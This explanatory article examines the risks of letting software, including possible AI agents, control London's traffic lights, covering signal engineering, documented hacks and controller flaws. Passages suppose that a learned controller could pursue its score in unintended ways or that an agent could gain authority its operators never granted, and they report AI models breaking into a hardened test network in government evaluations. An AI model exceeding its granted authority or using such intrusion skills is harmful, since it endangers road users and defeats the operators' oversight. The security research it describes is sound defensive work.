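# Security risks of autonomous software that controls city traffic lights and other infrastructure

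## How London's traffic lights are controlled

Operational technology consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the office systems that hold email and accounts. It opens valves in waterworks, switches electricity substations and changes traffic lights. For most of its history, its software has followed narrow rules that engineers wrote. Agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one, can now be used instead. People can break into either kind of software or feed it false information, and either kind can behave in ways nobody intended.

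Suppose that a system controlling London's traffic lights turns them all red. A criminal or a foreign state might have taken over the system, or somebody might have supplied it with false traffic data. The software might also have turned the lights red to meet its goal, such as reducing collisions, in a way its designers never considered. How plausible each cause is, and how bad the result would be, depend on which computer chooses the colour of a light, which computer can override that choice, and what a junction does when the link between the two fails.

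### From the road to the lamp

British engineers describe how a junction works using phases and stages. A phase is a set of movements that always get the same signal, such as northbound and southbound traffic at a simple crossroads. A stage is a group of phases that are green together. A plain crossroads might have three phases (north–south traffic, east–west traffic, pedestrians) and three stages with one phase in each. The distinction matters more at larger junctions, where a left-turn arrow may stay green through two successive stages while other phases change. One full round of the stages is a cycle. The signal controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that switches the lights at one junction or crossing, selects stages, but most of its timings apply to phases.

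When traffic builds up, the decision to adjust the lights begins with a detector, usually a loop of wire in a slot in the road. A car above it changes the loop's electrical properties, and electronics in a roadside cabinet register the loop as occupied. A communications unit in the cabinet sends the readings to the control computers. For coordinated control, the loops lie well upstream of the stop line, often just past the previous junction, so the computers receive the measurement some seconds before the car reaches the lights.

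Measurements from loops in the road go to the city's central computer system, which sends timings or requests to many signal controllers. In Britain this system is usually called Urban Traffic Control, or UTC. London's has included SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) for more than thirty years. The Transport Research Laboratory developed this program for the government in 1979. SCOOT is a form of adaptive control, which means it continuously adjusts signal timings to measured traffic. It uses the flow over each loop, the usual travel time to the stop line and the rate at which a queue drains on green to estimate how the queue will grow and shrink. It then tests small changes to the timings.

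The split is the division of the cycle among the stages, and SCOOT shifts it to balance the delays on competing approaches. It also alters the length of the whole cycle. The offset is the lag between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start at the next, and it determines whether a group of cars released by one green light arrives at another. Because an offset has no meaning for a junction on its own, SCOOT works on groups of neighbouring junctions, which engineers call regions. For offsets the calculation comes down to an index of roughly this form:

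P = Σ (dᵢ + k·sᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the predicted delay on approach i, sᵢ is the predicted number of stops, and k is the weight that engineers give to a stop relative to a unit of delay. SCOOT compares the index for the present offset, a slightly earlier one and a slightly later one, and uses the offset with the lowest value. Each move is only a few seconds, so the timings change gradually towards a better arrangement.

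Suppose this morning's result is four more seconds of green for traffic from the south. The central system waits the extra four seconds, then sends the cabinet a request for the next stage. The request specifies only the stage, and the controller sets the colour of each lamp using its own stored rules.

The minimum green is the shortest time that a phase must stay green, commonly seven seconds for vehicles. If a request to change the lights arrives three seconds into a green, the light stays green for another four. The intergreen is the time between the end of green for one movement and the start of green for a conflicting one. In Great Britain, the amber after a green lasts three seconds and the red-with-amber before a green lasts two, so the intergreen is five seconds if one directly follows the other. A car that crosses the line on amber needs longer to clear a wide junction, so engineers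 might set the intergreen there to seven seconds, with only red showing in every direction for two of them.

When the intergreen ends, the controller switches power to the new green lamps and reports the change of stage to the centre. Siemens' *ST950 Intersection controller*, a 2020 brochure for one model on the British market, describes two independent microprocessors, voltage monitoring on every lamp output, and a conflict monitor that turns all the signals off if conflicting movements are green together. A given London cabinet may well hold a different model, but the brochure is still a fair guide because British controllers follow a common national specification.

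In the thought experiment, every vehicle approach to a junction faces a red light, a state engineers call all-red. Junctions normally enter this state for a second or two during any long intergreen, and the controller can extend it when a detector picks up a slow vehicle still in the middle of the junction. Where a junction has a pedestrian stage that stops all traffic, all-red also occurs each time someone presses the button, and it lasts as long as people are crossing. If all of London's lights turned red, each junction would be in a state its designers allowed for, and only the duration and the number of junctions affected at once would be unusual.

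### Local limits and fall-back modes

The central system determines how long each stage should last, when the next should begin and how neighbouring junctions are coordinated. The controller in the cabinet stores the minimum green times, the intergreen times, the order of the colours and the list of phases that may be green together. A request for a combination of greens that isn't on that list has no effect, because the controller has no matching stage.

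Some requests reach the controller without passing through the centre. A hurry call is a signal, such as one from a fire station, that makes the controller move to a preset stage as soon as the minimum green and the intergreen allow, and hold it for a set time. The ST950 accepts eight hurry calls in order of priority. A person with the right keys can also open a separate panel in the cabinet and change the stages by hand.

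If the link to the centre fails, the controller changes to a fall-back mode, a simpler way of working that needs no outside instructions. Siemens lists several modes that could serve:

- Cableless linking runs the junction from a stored timetable and the controller's own clock. Neighbouring junctions stay in step without exchanging any messages, provided that their clocks agree. The ST950 stores 16 such plans, and it can take its time from the mains frequency, an internal crystal, a network time server or GPS.
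- Vehicle actuation uses the junction's own detectors. A green continues while cars keep arriving, up to a maximum.
- MOVA is a more elaborate local method, which optimises a junction from inside the cabinet. Engineers often choose it for isolated junctions in normal service as well.
- Fixed-time working gives every stage a preset length whatever the traffic.

Engineers set the order of preference for fallback modes when they configure each site, so two junctions on the same road may behave differently after the same failure. Loss of contact with the central system triggers the fallback, so a junction may not fall back at all if that system keeps sending well-formed requests, even badly chosen ones.

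All these rules are stored in a configuration, a set of data that engineers prepare on a separate computer and load into the cabinet. It is not entirely clear how well the configuration is protected from remote changes. Siemens' browser interface blocks remote changes to a protected class of settings, as the national specification requires. But the same product can also receive a complete new configuration from a central office, which either takes effect remotely or waits until an engineer activates it at the roadside, depending on national rules. The controller reads the safety limits from the cabinet, but who can rewrite them depends at least as much on the activation rule as on the hardware.

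### London's network

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, runs the traffic signals on its own main roads and on borough roads, which make up 95 per cent of London's roads. In 2023, when it signed eight-year contracts with Yunex Traffic and Telent for services that keep the road network moving, TfL said it managed all of the capital's 6,400 automated junctions and pedestrian crossings. It is therefore responsible for all of these signals, even though 35 highway authorities share the streets.

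Most of London's 6,400 signal sites, but not all, are connected to one central system. In June 2024 TfL announced that it had moved its connected signals to a new cloud-based system, the Real Time Optimiser, over two weeks and without any effect on traffic. The move covered just under 4,000 junctions, another 1,500 pedestrian crossings and the more than 16,000 detectors that serve them. The supplier, Yunex Traffic (2024), put the total at approximately 5,500 sites, which leaves about 900 that presumably work on their own. A command sent through the central system could therefore reach about six sites in seven. SCOOT uses live measurements to optimise only 4,300 signals, according to TfL's *London on the move*, a plan from January 2026. The other 1,200 or so connected sites probably run on stored plans or local control while the centre monitors them, although neither TfL nor the supplier states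 this explicitly.

The Real Time Optimiser is the central platform that connects the sites and carries the requests. Its name is a little misleading, because SCOOT, which runs on top of it, does the optimising. The platform is "cloud-based", meaning that its software runs on hosted servers rather than on machines in TfL's own control room. Staff operate it from a web browser, and the supplier upgrades it automatically. People are still closely involved, as TfL's control centre staff use the system to respond to incidents on the roads and its engineers review the timings of 1,300 signals every year.

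The platform is also meant to run SCOOT's successor, Fusion. *Siemens adapts to London Fusion* (Hill, 2020) reported that TfL and Siemens Mobility, whose traffic business later became Yunex Traffic, had launched Fusion at a handful of "living laboratory" junctions. There were seven of these sites by the time Highways News covered the early results. Fusion differs from SCOOT mainly in the data it uses and how far ahead it predicts. SCOOT relies largely on loops in the road and is designed to reduce delay and stops for vehicles. Fusion can also use data from buses and connected vehicles. It runs a continuous simulation of the whole network, a "digital twin", to forecast the effect of a signal change before making it. TfL can set it to favour buses, pedestrians or cyclists over cars.

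Traffic Technology Today reported in January 2026 that TfL was expanding its use of cameras that distinguish between pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, taxis and lorries, and that an agreement with the boroughs would give it data from over 1,000 of these cameras. Later phases of Fusion will be able to use data from this kind of sensor. TfL has also fitted 2,080 signals with bus priority, which adjusts the timings for an approaching bus, and intends to fit all 3,500 signals on bus routes by 2030.

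The change from SCOOT to Fusion is at an early stage. In the January 2026 plan, TfL wrote that installation had begun and set targets of 500 Fusion sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year (March 2026) and 4,350 by the end of 2030/31. Even if TfL met the first target, reaching 4,350 would take about 770 conversions a year for five years, so for the rest of the decade some London junctions will run on SCOOT and their neighbours on Fusion. TfL expects the change to improve journey times by 5 to 14 per cent.

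### Three kinds of software

SCOOT can be called a fixed-rule optimiser. Engineers specified the traffic model, the quantity to minimise and the size of the permitted steps, and the program calculates the timings. Given the same measurements and settings, it produces the same timings, and an engineer can trace an unwanted result to a detector reading or a weight. The program can still be badly wrong if a loop has failed or the readings are false, because it will calculate the best timings for traffic that does not exist. But it can make only a few kinds of mistake, because it can change only splits, cycle times and offsets.

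Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. It is a form of training in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. For a junction, the designers would specify what the software observes (the queues on each approach and the stage now showing), what it can do every few seconds (keep the stage or change it) and a score, for example minus one point for each waiting vehicle. Over many simulated days the training adjusts the software's internal numbers so as to raise the expected total

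E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores at successive moments and γ, a number slightly below one, makes distant scores count for less than near ones. Nobody writes the rule for when to change the lights. It emerges from the training, in a form that is hard to read, and the designers' intentions enter only through the score and the simulated traffic. A mistake in either can produce behaviour that no engineer asked for and that no line of code explains.

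A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The model is connected to tools, which are functions the agent can call to look up the queue on a given road, change a timing plan or send a message to the police. Such an agent could read an engineer's note about a burst water main, work out which streets the closure affects, draft new timings for a dozen junctions and put them into effect. SCOOT cannot do this, because traffic models do not represent events like burst water mains. The drawback is that the agent's inputs include ordinary prose written by many people, and it can take any action its tools allow, which may include more than adjusting splits and offsets.

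London's present system is an adaptive optimiser. This is certain for SCOOT but slightly less clear for Fusion, because TfL refers to Fusion's "AI-driven engine". When Yunex Traffic announced that Greater Manchester had chosen the same product, it described a combination of adaptive and predictive control with traffic modelling and forecasting, as one would expect of a fixed-rule optimiser with richer data and a better model. A forecasting component may well have learned from past traffic, which would make its predictions harder to inspect but would not make the system an agent that devises its own actions. These are sales descriptions and do not disclose the algorithm, but neither TfL nor the supplier claims that Fusion learned its control rule by trial and error, or that a language model chooses London's signal stages. An agent controlling London's lights is still a supposition about a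 future deployment.

### Four levels of authority

Understanding such a deployment requires knowing both what kind of software it uses and what that software may do without human approval. On the second point, "control of London's traffic lights" could mean at least four things.

| Level of authority | What the software can do | What stands between it and the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Advising staff | Propose timings or a response to an incident | A person, who carries out the proposal or drops it |
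| Setting timings within limits | Change splits, cycle times and offsets inside ranges that engineers have fixed | Those ranges, then the controller's stored rules |
| Commanding stages | Request any stage at any connected junction at any moment | The controller's stored rules |
| Changing the configuration | Rewrite the stored rules themselves, including stages, intergreens and fall-back order | Whatever check applies before a new configuration takes effect |

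SCOOT has authority to set timings within limits, and Fusion is taking over that role. The central system beneath them has more authority, because it turns their timings into requests for stages and could in principle send requests that no optimiser had prompted. Anyone who obtained the central system's powers could do the same, whether a staff member using a browser, an intruder with a stolen password or an agent that TfL had deliberately connected to it. Engineers normally hold the authority to change the configuration, and where the rules require changes to be activated at the roadside, someone has to travel to the junction.

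The level of authority and the kind of software vary independently. A very capable language-model agent that only advises staff cannot turn a light red unless a person acts on its advice. Even a ten-line script, if it has authority to command stages, can ask several thousand junctions for their pedestrian stage at the same moment. Capability matters mostly in combination with authority. It affects how well the software copes with unusual conditions, how convincingly it can argue for a bad proposal, and whether it might gain a level of authority that its operators did not grant.

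## The case for giving software more control

Transport authorities, suppliers and researchers who want to give software more control usually start by pointing out how badly many traffic lights work today. *Chat2SPaT* (2025), a paper on managing signal plans with a language model, reports that agencies still use fixed timings more than any other method, mainly because they are cheap and reliable. Engineers prepare separate plans for different times of day and days of the week, and enter the timings for each junction by hand.

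### Why timings go out of date

A fixed plan suits the traffic that engineers counted when they wrote it. If a school opens or a borough closes a side street to through traffic, the plan stays the same until somebody revises it. Adaptive control reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SCOOT also relies on settings that engineers enter, such as usual travel times, and these become less accurate over time.

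In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity wrote that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30 per cent over time, and that many authorities cannot afford to recalibrate it manually. VivaCity is a British company that makes camera sensors and signal-control software, and it sells a competing product, so the figure needs some caution. But at TfL's rate of 1,300 signal reviews a year, reviewing all 6,400 of London's sites would take about five years.

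There is also evidence from INRIX, a traffic-data company that was not selling signal control. In 2021, 39 authorities received government grants of £250,000 or £500,000 to maintain their signals, and INRIX compared journeys in Hertfordshire before and after the work. Highways News' *Traffic Signal improvement funding proved to have benefitted traffic flows* reports improvements of 15 to 40 per cent at the upgraded junctions, with delays halved at one of them. Neglected signals evidently waste a lot of time, but the figures suggest that ordinary maintenance can recover much of it, which weakens them as an argument for new software.

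Another complaint is that the older systems make it harder for cities to favour buses, cyclists and pedestrians. The University of Southampton's *Defining the future of urban road traffic control* explains that most of the algorithms now in use date from the 1970s, when engineers had little live data and wanted to get as many vehicles as possible through a junction.

### What people cannot do by hand

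Human control, the usual alternative to more automation, also fails. A Shanghai police officer told Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) that more than half the local force used to spend the morning peak watching bottlenecks, adjusting lights by hand and hurrying to the worst traffic. Maria Chli, a computer scientist at Aston University in Birmingham, told Traffic Technology Today that "it just didn't work" when a person operated the A38's tidal route in and out of the city. She began working on signals after sitting in jams there.

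These are anecdotes, and both come from people with a reason to welcome the software. The limit on manual control is easier to establish. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, the city's control centre typically makes over 1,000 live signal adjustments a month, which is about 33 a day. TfL says its present system optimises 4,300 signals every second.

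Speed matters because junctions affect each other. An operator who sees a long queue can give it a longer green light, but the released cars may fill the next street and block the junction beyond it. On Shanghai's busy Wanhangdu and Yuyuan Roads, queues used to spill back into the junctions upstream. The city's software now holds some traffic at the upstream lights and releases it in batches, timed to match the lights downstream. An operator doing this by hand would have to watch several junctions at once and accept a longer queue at one junction to prevent a worse queue at another.

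### What London expects to gain

When TfL (2026) published its plan for London's roads, it forecast that the upgraded Fusion system could reduce delays by up to 14 per cent and bring £1 billion in benefits through shorter journeys.

It is not entirely clear what the 14 per cent refers to. The announcement applies it to delays, while the plan promises a 5 to 14 per cent improvement in journey times. On a 30-minute bus trip with 10 minutes of delay, cutting the delay by 14 per cent saves 84 seconds, while cutting the journey time by 14 per cent saves more than four minutes.

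TfL also does not say how long the £1 billion in benefits would take to accrue. It estimates that congestion costs London £3.9 billion a year. If that cost fell in proportion to delay, a 5 to 14 per cent reduction would save roughly £200 million to £550 million a year. The savings would reach £1 billion after two to five years of full operation, so the size of the forecast is plausible. Advocates of automation fairly point out that leaving the lights as they are also has a cost, and even £200 million a year is a large sum to give up.

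### How a learned controller works

Some researchers want to go further than Fusion and let the software work out its own control rule through reinforcement learning. *Fully-Autonomous, Vision-based Traffic Signal Control* (Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis, 2022) describes such a system from Aston University in unusual detail.

The controller receives a colour camera image of a junction, shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels, with no separate vehicle counts or queue measurements. Every few seconds (five, for example), it either keeps the current stage or switches to another permitted one, within minimum and maximum green times. It gains one point for each car that passes through safely and loses one for each car waiting. Buses and emergency vehicles are worth five points instead of one, so an ambulance held at a red light lowers the score as much as five waiting cars.

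A neural network turns each image into a probability for every available stage. Training starts with more or less random choices in a simulator and then repeats one calculation many times:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] · [ Σₜ rₜ ]

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network assigns to stage aₜ given image sₜ, and rₜ is the score at that step. The first bracket is the direction in which to adjust the network's internal numbers to make the choices in run i more likely. The second bracket is the total score for that run, which determines how strongly to adjust them in that direction. The researchers averaged over 10 runs of 100 steps each, adjusted the network slightly, and repeated the process, so choices that tended to go with high scores became more common.

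In simulation, the trained controller moved vehicles through the junction faster than fixed timings, a loop-based system or an earlier learned controller. The team also varied the simulated light and weather so that the network would not depend on one kind of image. This mostly worked, but in snow a pretrained controller at first did worse than one trained from scratch, because snow hid the features the pretrained controller had learned to use.

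Newer simulations also favour learned controllers, though the size of the gain depends on the baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46.3 per cent compared with fixed timings, but by 34.4 per cent compared with vehicle actuation, which already responds to arriving cars. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a more demanding baseline, actuated control that engineers had optimised, and a realistic set of eight signal phases. Its learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement.

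### Do the gains survive on the street?

The main objection to these results is that simulated drivers, cameras and weather are more predictable than real ones. A controller may also encounter traffic unlike any it was trained on. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand first among the obstacles to practical use.

Early evidence that the Aston system worked on real streets was weaker than its publicity suggested. Aston University (2022) announced that the researchers had tested it on a real junction. In the paper, the team ran the network on images from TfL's cameras at places such as Piccadilly Circus and Oxford Circus, and mapped which parts of each image influenced its choices. Buses and emergency vehicles had a strong influence, as intended, but the network did not control any lights. George Vogiatzis, one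 of the researchers, later recalled that in early London work the system had confused buses with Royal Mail lorries of similar size and colour, and given both priority. The system began controlling three junctions in Coventry in November 2023. Chli reported good results, especially in dense or unpredictable traffic, but gave no figures.

With Transport for Greater Manchester, VivaCity built a simulation from its own sensor data, trained a controller in it, and then connected the controller to real lights. By 2021 one agent was controlling five junctions on a main route at the edge of Manchester and Salford. At another junction the software ran from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring, and sent alerts when something went wrong. In VivaCity's simulation of six junctions, waiting times were 45 per cent lower than under vehicle actuation. Early results from the street showed journey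 times about 30 per cent lower on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, the county's digital programme, gives a figure of 23 per cent for one Salford junction. Waiting time and journey time are different measures, so it is hard to tell exactly how far the street results fell short of the simulation, but the gain on the street was still substantial.

In Cambridge, the learned controller only matched the existing local method, MOVA, for motor traffic. VivaCity notes that the evaluation was independent and that engineers had recently checked MOVA's settings against real traffic. The learned controller did detect pedestrians and cyclists better, so it could give them priority without slowing cars.

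The comparison with a well-tuned rival probably explains much of the difference between Salford and Cambridge. Henry Liu, a traffic engineer at the University of Michigan, made the same point about his own system, which had cut stops by up to 30 per cent in a Michigan town with old fixed timings. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," he said in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*.

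Advocates can still fairly reply that few junctions are as well maintained as the one in Cambridge, and that software that matches a freshly tuned system would be valuable if it stayed that good without regular visits from an engineer. A short trial cannot show whether it would, because that requires results from the same junctions over several years.

Two trials of software that plans with an explicit traffic model, instead of learning by trial and error, are more encouraging. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) reports that a pilot of a system called Surtrac in Pittsburgh cut travel times by 25 per cent and waiting by 40 per cent. In Huddersfield, a university team took control of one corridor in June 2023, when a concert for about 33,000 people coincided with the evening peak. They simulated many strategies the day before and loaded the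 best into SCOOT. Mauro Vallati, who led the work, said that 60 per cent fewer vehicles queued or were delayed, and that the strategy performed 10 to 20 per cent better than it had in simulation. The Huddersfield trial covered only one evening on one road, but it shows that such software doesn't always perform worse on the street than in simulation.

Vallati also used the trial to argue for giving the software more control. Because SCOOT released its sensor data only after some hours, the team had to choose from strategies prepared in advance. He would prefer to read the sensors live and change the settings immediately, provided someone had first confirmed that the changes were correct and safe.

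### Advice without control

Google's Green Light gives software much less authority. It uses the movements of phones running Google Maps to infer how a junction's lights work and where drivers stop repeatedly, then recommends new timings. City engineers decide whether to use them. About 20 cities take part. In Vancouver, which joined in July 2026, Google has no connection to the signal system and does not receive the existing timing plans (Daily Hive, *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, 2026).

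Software can considerably reduce delays and stops just by advising engineers. Boston has applied Green Light's recommendations at 114 junctions, and INRIX's evaluation of the second phase found that delay fell by an average of 13.5 per cent and unnecessary stops by 20 per cent. That is close to TfL's most optimistic estimate for Fusion, although Boston had a different starting point and its engineers chose which junctions to change.

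The engineers' veto has also proved useful. Seattle reversed one change that brought no net benefit. Greater Manchester's staff often ignored Green Light's recommendations, which accounted only for how often cars stopped, because they had deliberately timed lights to favour buses or keep drivers out of residential streets. A system with direct control would have needed those aims in its score, and a badly chosen score can cause more serious problems than inconvenience to bus passengers. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) addresses the difficulty of choosing a score for junctions with pedestrians.

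Green Light's weakness is its slow response. According to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), an engineer can put a recommendation into effect in as little as five minutes. That is quick for a permanent change to a signal plan but slow when a queue is about to block a junction. The case for giving software direct control is therefore strongest for events that develop faster than staff can review proposals.

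### Language models that set timings

A language model might also help during unusual events. Wei and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, tested this in simulation, using a language model to adjust a junction's ordinary controller when an incident occurred. With DeepSeek-V3 in very heavy traffic, an ambulance's average delay fell from 97.6 seconds to 5.2 seconds the first time the system handled the incident, and to zero the second time. With ChatGPT-4o, the delay fell only to 71 seconds the first time and to 6.3 seconds the second. A simpler version without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the ordinary controller at helping elderly people to cross. The benefit depended heavily on the model and how the researchers used it.

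Chinese cities already use related systems on their streets. Xinhua's report on Shanghai and Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), on Beijing's Haidian district, both use the term "large model", which usually means a large language model or something built like one. A third system, in Beijing's Chaoyang district, consists of five cooperating agents, but Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) does not specify what kind of model they use.

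| Place | What the software does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, Beijing: 19 junctions | Produces about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and extends greens by 1 to 15 seconds | At 13 of the junctions, speeds up about 21 per cent and a congestion index down about 19 per cent |
| Chaoyang, Beijing: 62 junctions | Diagnoses congestion, writes new plans and sends them to the lights | Delay down by at least 15 per cent on average at main junctions, and stops down 25.2 per cent on a coordinated route |
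| Shanghai: more than 1,200 junctions | Adjusts lights and proposes wider changes, such as altered lanes | Speeds up 4.1 per cent at junctions, 14.3 per cent on 15 main roads and 12 per cent in five areas |

Near Changhai Hospital in Shanghai, the software traced a recurring jam to cars queuing on the road for a full car park. After the authorities coordinated 20 surrounding junctions, average speeds rose by 13.2 per cent even though traffic had grown by 14.9 per cent. An optimiser like SCOOT would have detected the queue but not its cause.

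These deployments matter more for the authority they give software than for the percentage gains reported. The Chaoyang account describes a closed loop in which one agent writes a timing plan and another puts it into effect without a person approving it. It is harder to judge how much of the benefit comes from the large models, because Haidian replaced fixed timings and the articles describe no comparison with a well-tuned conventional optimiser. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a research review, found support for using such models to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and configure controllers within bounds. It found no evidence that they control signals better than specialised methods, and the signal-control studies it covered ran in simulation or offline.

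## The view that break-ins are the main danger

Supporters of automation consider how much the software could relieve traffic jams, but many security researchers worry more about who else could use the controls. Anyone who gets into the central system gains all its authority at once, without having to manipulate SCOOT or an agent. On this view, access is the weak point, and the software's sophistication matters much less.

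Automation still matters because the more authority an agent has, the worse a successful break-in becomes. If TfL let an agent command stages at about 5,500 connected sites, a thief with the agent's password could command them too. An agent also adds ways in, because it needs its own account, its own link to the signals and, in most cases, an outside company to run the model. London's cloud-based platform already has several ways in, through an employee, the hosting company or the supplier.

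### Two engineers in Los Angeles

The best-known case of hostile signal control involved people who already worked on the lights. In August 2006, during a labour dispute between Los Angeles and a union representing its traffic engineers, managers blocked the engineers' access to the signal computers as a precaution. According to prosecutors, two engineers got in anyway and altered the signals at four of the city's several thousand junctions, including one by the airport. The changes caused congestion for days, and the city took four days to get its control system fully working again. Both men later pleaded guilty to accessing a city computer illegally.

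The engineers only had to regain access to controls they normally used and did not need a flaw in the signal controllers, which fits the researchers' argument about authority. The case is weaker evidence about outsiders, because the two men already knew which junctions mattered and how the system would respond, and a stranger would have had to learn both. A capable agent might remove some of that advantage, because an intruder who took it over could specify the result they wanted and let the agent find the junctions.

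### Nearly a hundred junctions in Michigan

Outsiders have taken control of real lights too, though with the owner's consent. In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues at the University of Michigan investigated a networked signal system then in use in the United States. The network linked nearly 100 junctions by radio. The consent came from a local road agency, according to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan’s Traffic Lights* (2014).

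The team found mostly carelessness. The radio links had no encryption, devices kept their factory usernames and passwords, and the controllers ran software with publicly known flaws. Ghena and colleagues blamed "systemic failures by the designers". An attacker who exploited these weaknesses could get green lights along a chosen route, or turn lights red to cause congestion and slow emergency vehicles during another attack.

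The paper cited a Boston study which found that retiming 60 junctions could save $1.2 million a year, or about $55 a day per junction. That is the cost of mediocre timings, and a junction that an attacker held at red would cost far more.

The attackers could not cause collisions by giving crossing traffic green lights at the same time. American cabinets contain a separate conflict monitor, which overrides the controller and sets the lights to flashing red if it detects a forbidden combination. The monitor offers less protection against a red light that lasts too long, because red in every direction isn't a conflict. A technician has to visit the cabinet to reset the monitor, so an intruder who triggered it could put a junction out of normal service for some time.

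The US government took the paper seriously. The same month, the Federal Highway Administration issued its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014), which alerted state transport departments and repeated known ways to protect the network between the control centre and the street. The Michigan findings show that a public body can run safety-critical equipment for years without changing its passwords. They are now twelve years old and concern one agency's equipment, so they cannot show how secure London's signals are.

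### Seventeen flaws in three controllers

The Michigan team got in mainly through weak networks and passwords. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, examined the next stage, when a controller has accepted an input and acts on it. They studied three programs whose source code is public:

- Open Controller comes from a project of the City of Helsinki, Aalto University and a company called Conveqs. It controlled signals in field trials in the city's Jätkäsaari district in 2024 and 2025.
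- SCOPE, which is unrelated to SCOOT, received funding from the US Department of Transportation. It pairs a primary controller with a secondary one that checks it. Its developer reported a field test at a junction in Orlando, Florida, in 2013.
- openTLC is an open-source program written in the Python language. The paper mentions no field trial for it.

The researchers built a testing tool that extracts a controller's safety rules, feeds the original software many different inputs, and checks the lights it would show. One rule is that conflicting movements must never be green together. Another concerns the intergreen:

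sⱼ − eᵢ ≥ Dᵢⱼ

Here eᵢ is when green ends for movement i, sⱼ is when green begins for movement j, and Dᵢⱼ is the intergreen time the junction needs between them. The order of i and j matters because cars leaving one approach may take longer to clear the junction than cars leaving the other. Open Controller read the table of intergreen times with i and j swapped. In one test, the junction needed a one-second gap but the controller left none, and both movements were briefly green.

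Gao and Liu found 17 flaws in all and sorted them by the access that an attacker would need.

| Access needed | Flaws | Effects in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A network connection, with no password | 4 | An outsider stops the controller or sets its lights; amber disappears; pedestrians get half their time |
| Permission to send detector readings | 4 | The controller crashes or locks; one movement waits ten minutes; the gap between greens is too short |
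| Control of local engineering settings | 1 | The secondary controller crashes |
| None, because the flaw appears in ordinary operation or after a fault | 7 | Conflicting greens; ignored intergreens; a failed safety check that goes unnoticed |
| No known way in | 1 | The secondary controller accepts lights that do not match |

One of the four network flaws comes close to the thought experiment. In the tested set-up, Open Controller's message system had no access controls, so anyone who could reach it could stop the controller or set the lights directly. SCOPE similarly accepted engineering settings for its timings from the network without a password, and it didn't check whether they made sense. With one bad setting, lights went from green to red with no amber in all ten runs, although conflicting movements were never green together. Another cut the total time for a pedestrian crossing from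 ten seconds to five. The fourth flaw was that a green light could go straight to red when Open Controller restarted.

Someone who could only send detector readings could still do damage. In one test, constant demand on one approach kept a conflicting movement waiting for 600 seconds. After the researchers corrected the program, the same movement got a green light in about 28 seconds. These flaws overlap with false-data attacks, in which the attacker never touches the controls.

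The seven flaws that need no attacker count against the view that break-ins are the main danger. In one long run, openTLC violated its intergreens 54 times, across 19 pairs of movements. It also gave green to three pairs of crossing movements at once, because its list of conflicts left them out. Open Controller changed phase 17 times in the first eight seconds after starting up, which led to conflicting greens. A city using this software could have had dangerous lights without any attack. A security researcher could fairly reply that an intruder needs to do less to cause harm when the software already has so many faults.

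The fixes support both sides. Giving detectors and controllers separate permissions fixed the worst vulnerability, because the message system then rejected stop commands from a detector's account but still accepted them from an authorised one. Simple checks on timings restored the amber light and the full crossing time. But the restart flaw required a correction to the program itself, because staff authorised to restart the controller would also have triggered it.

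These flaws would not necessarily cause collisions on a street. Gao and Liu ran the software on ordinary computers and did not test the protection in the cabinet, so a conflict monitor might have caught the conflicting greens. The component that links Open Controller to real signals is also not public. The closest thing to a monitor in the study was SCOPE's secondary controller, and it did badly. It disagreed with the primary controller in all 83 samples from one run, while the primary kept reporting that everything was valid. When the researchers shut the secondary down, the primary stayed green instead of changing to all-red.

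The paper provides no direct evidence about the commercial controllers in London's cabinets. The researchers could examine these three because the code is open, and closed products may be better or worse. Buyers of closed products depend on the manufacturer's tests and the national specification, both written mainly with faults in mind.

### The price of an attack

Until recently, a serious break-in took skilled people days or weeks, and few of them were interested in traffic lights. AI has reduced the skilled labor required. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from its hardest range so far.

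Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences, which include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that detects malicious activity on the machines. The designers did not deliberately build in a route through the network. Each model started with a machine on the network and no account, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

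| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra was run 12 times. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, which would still be very high.

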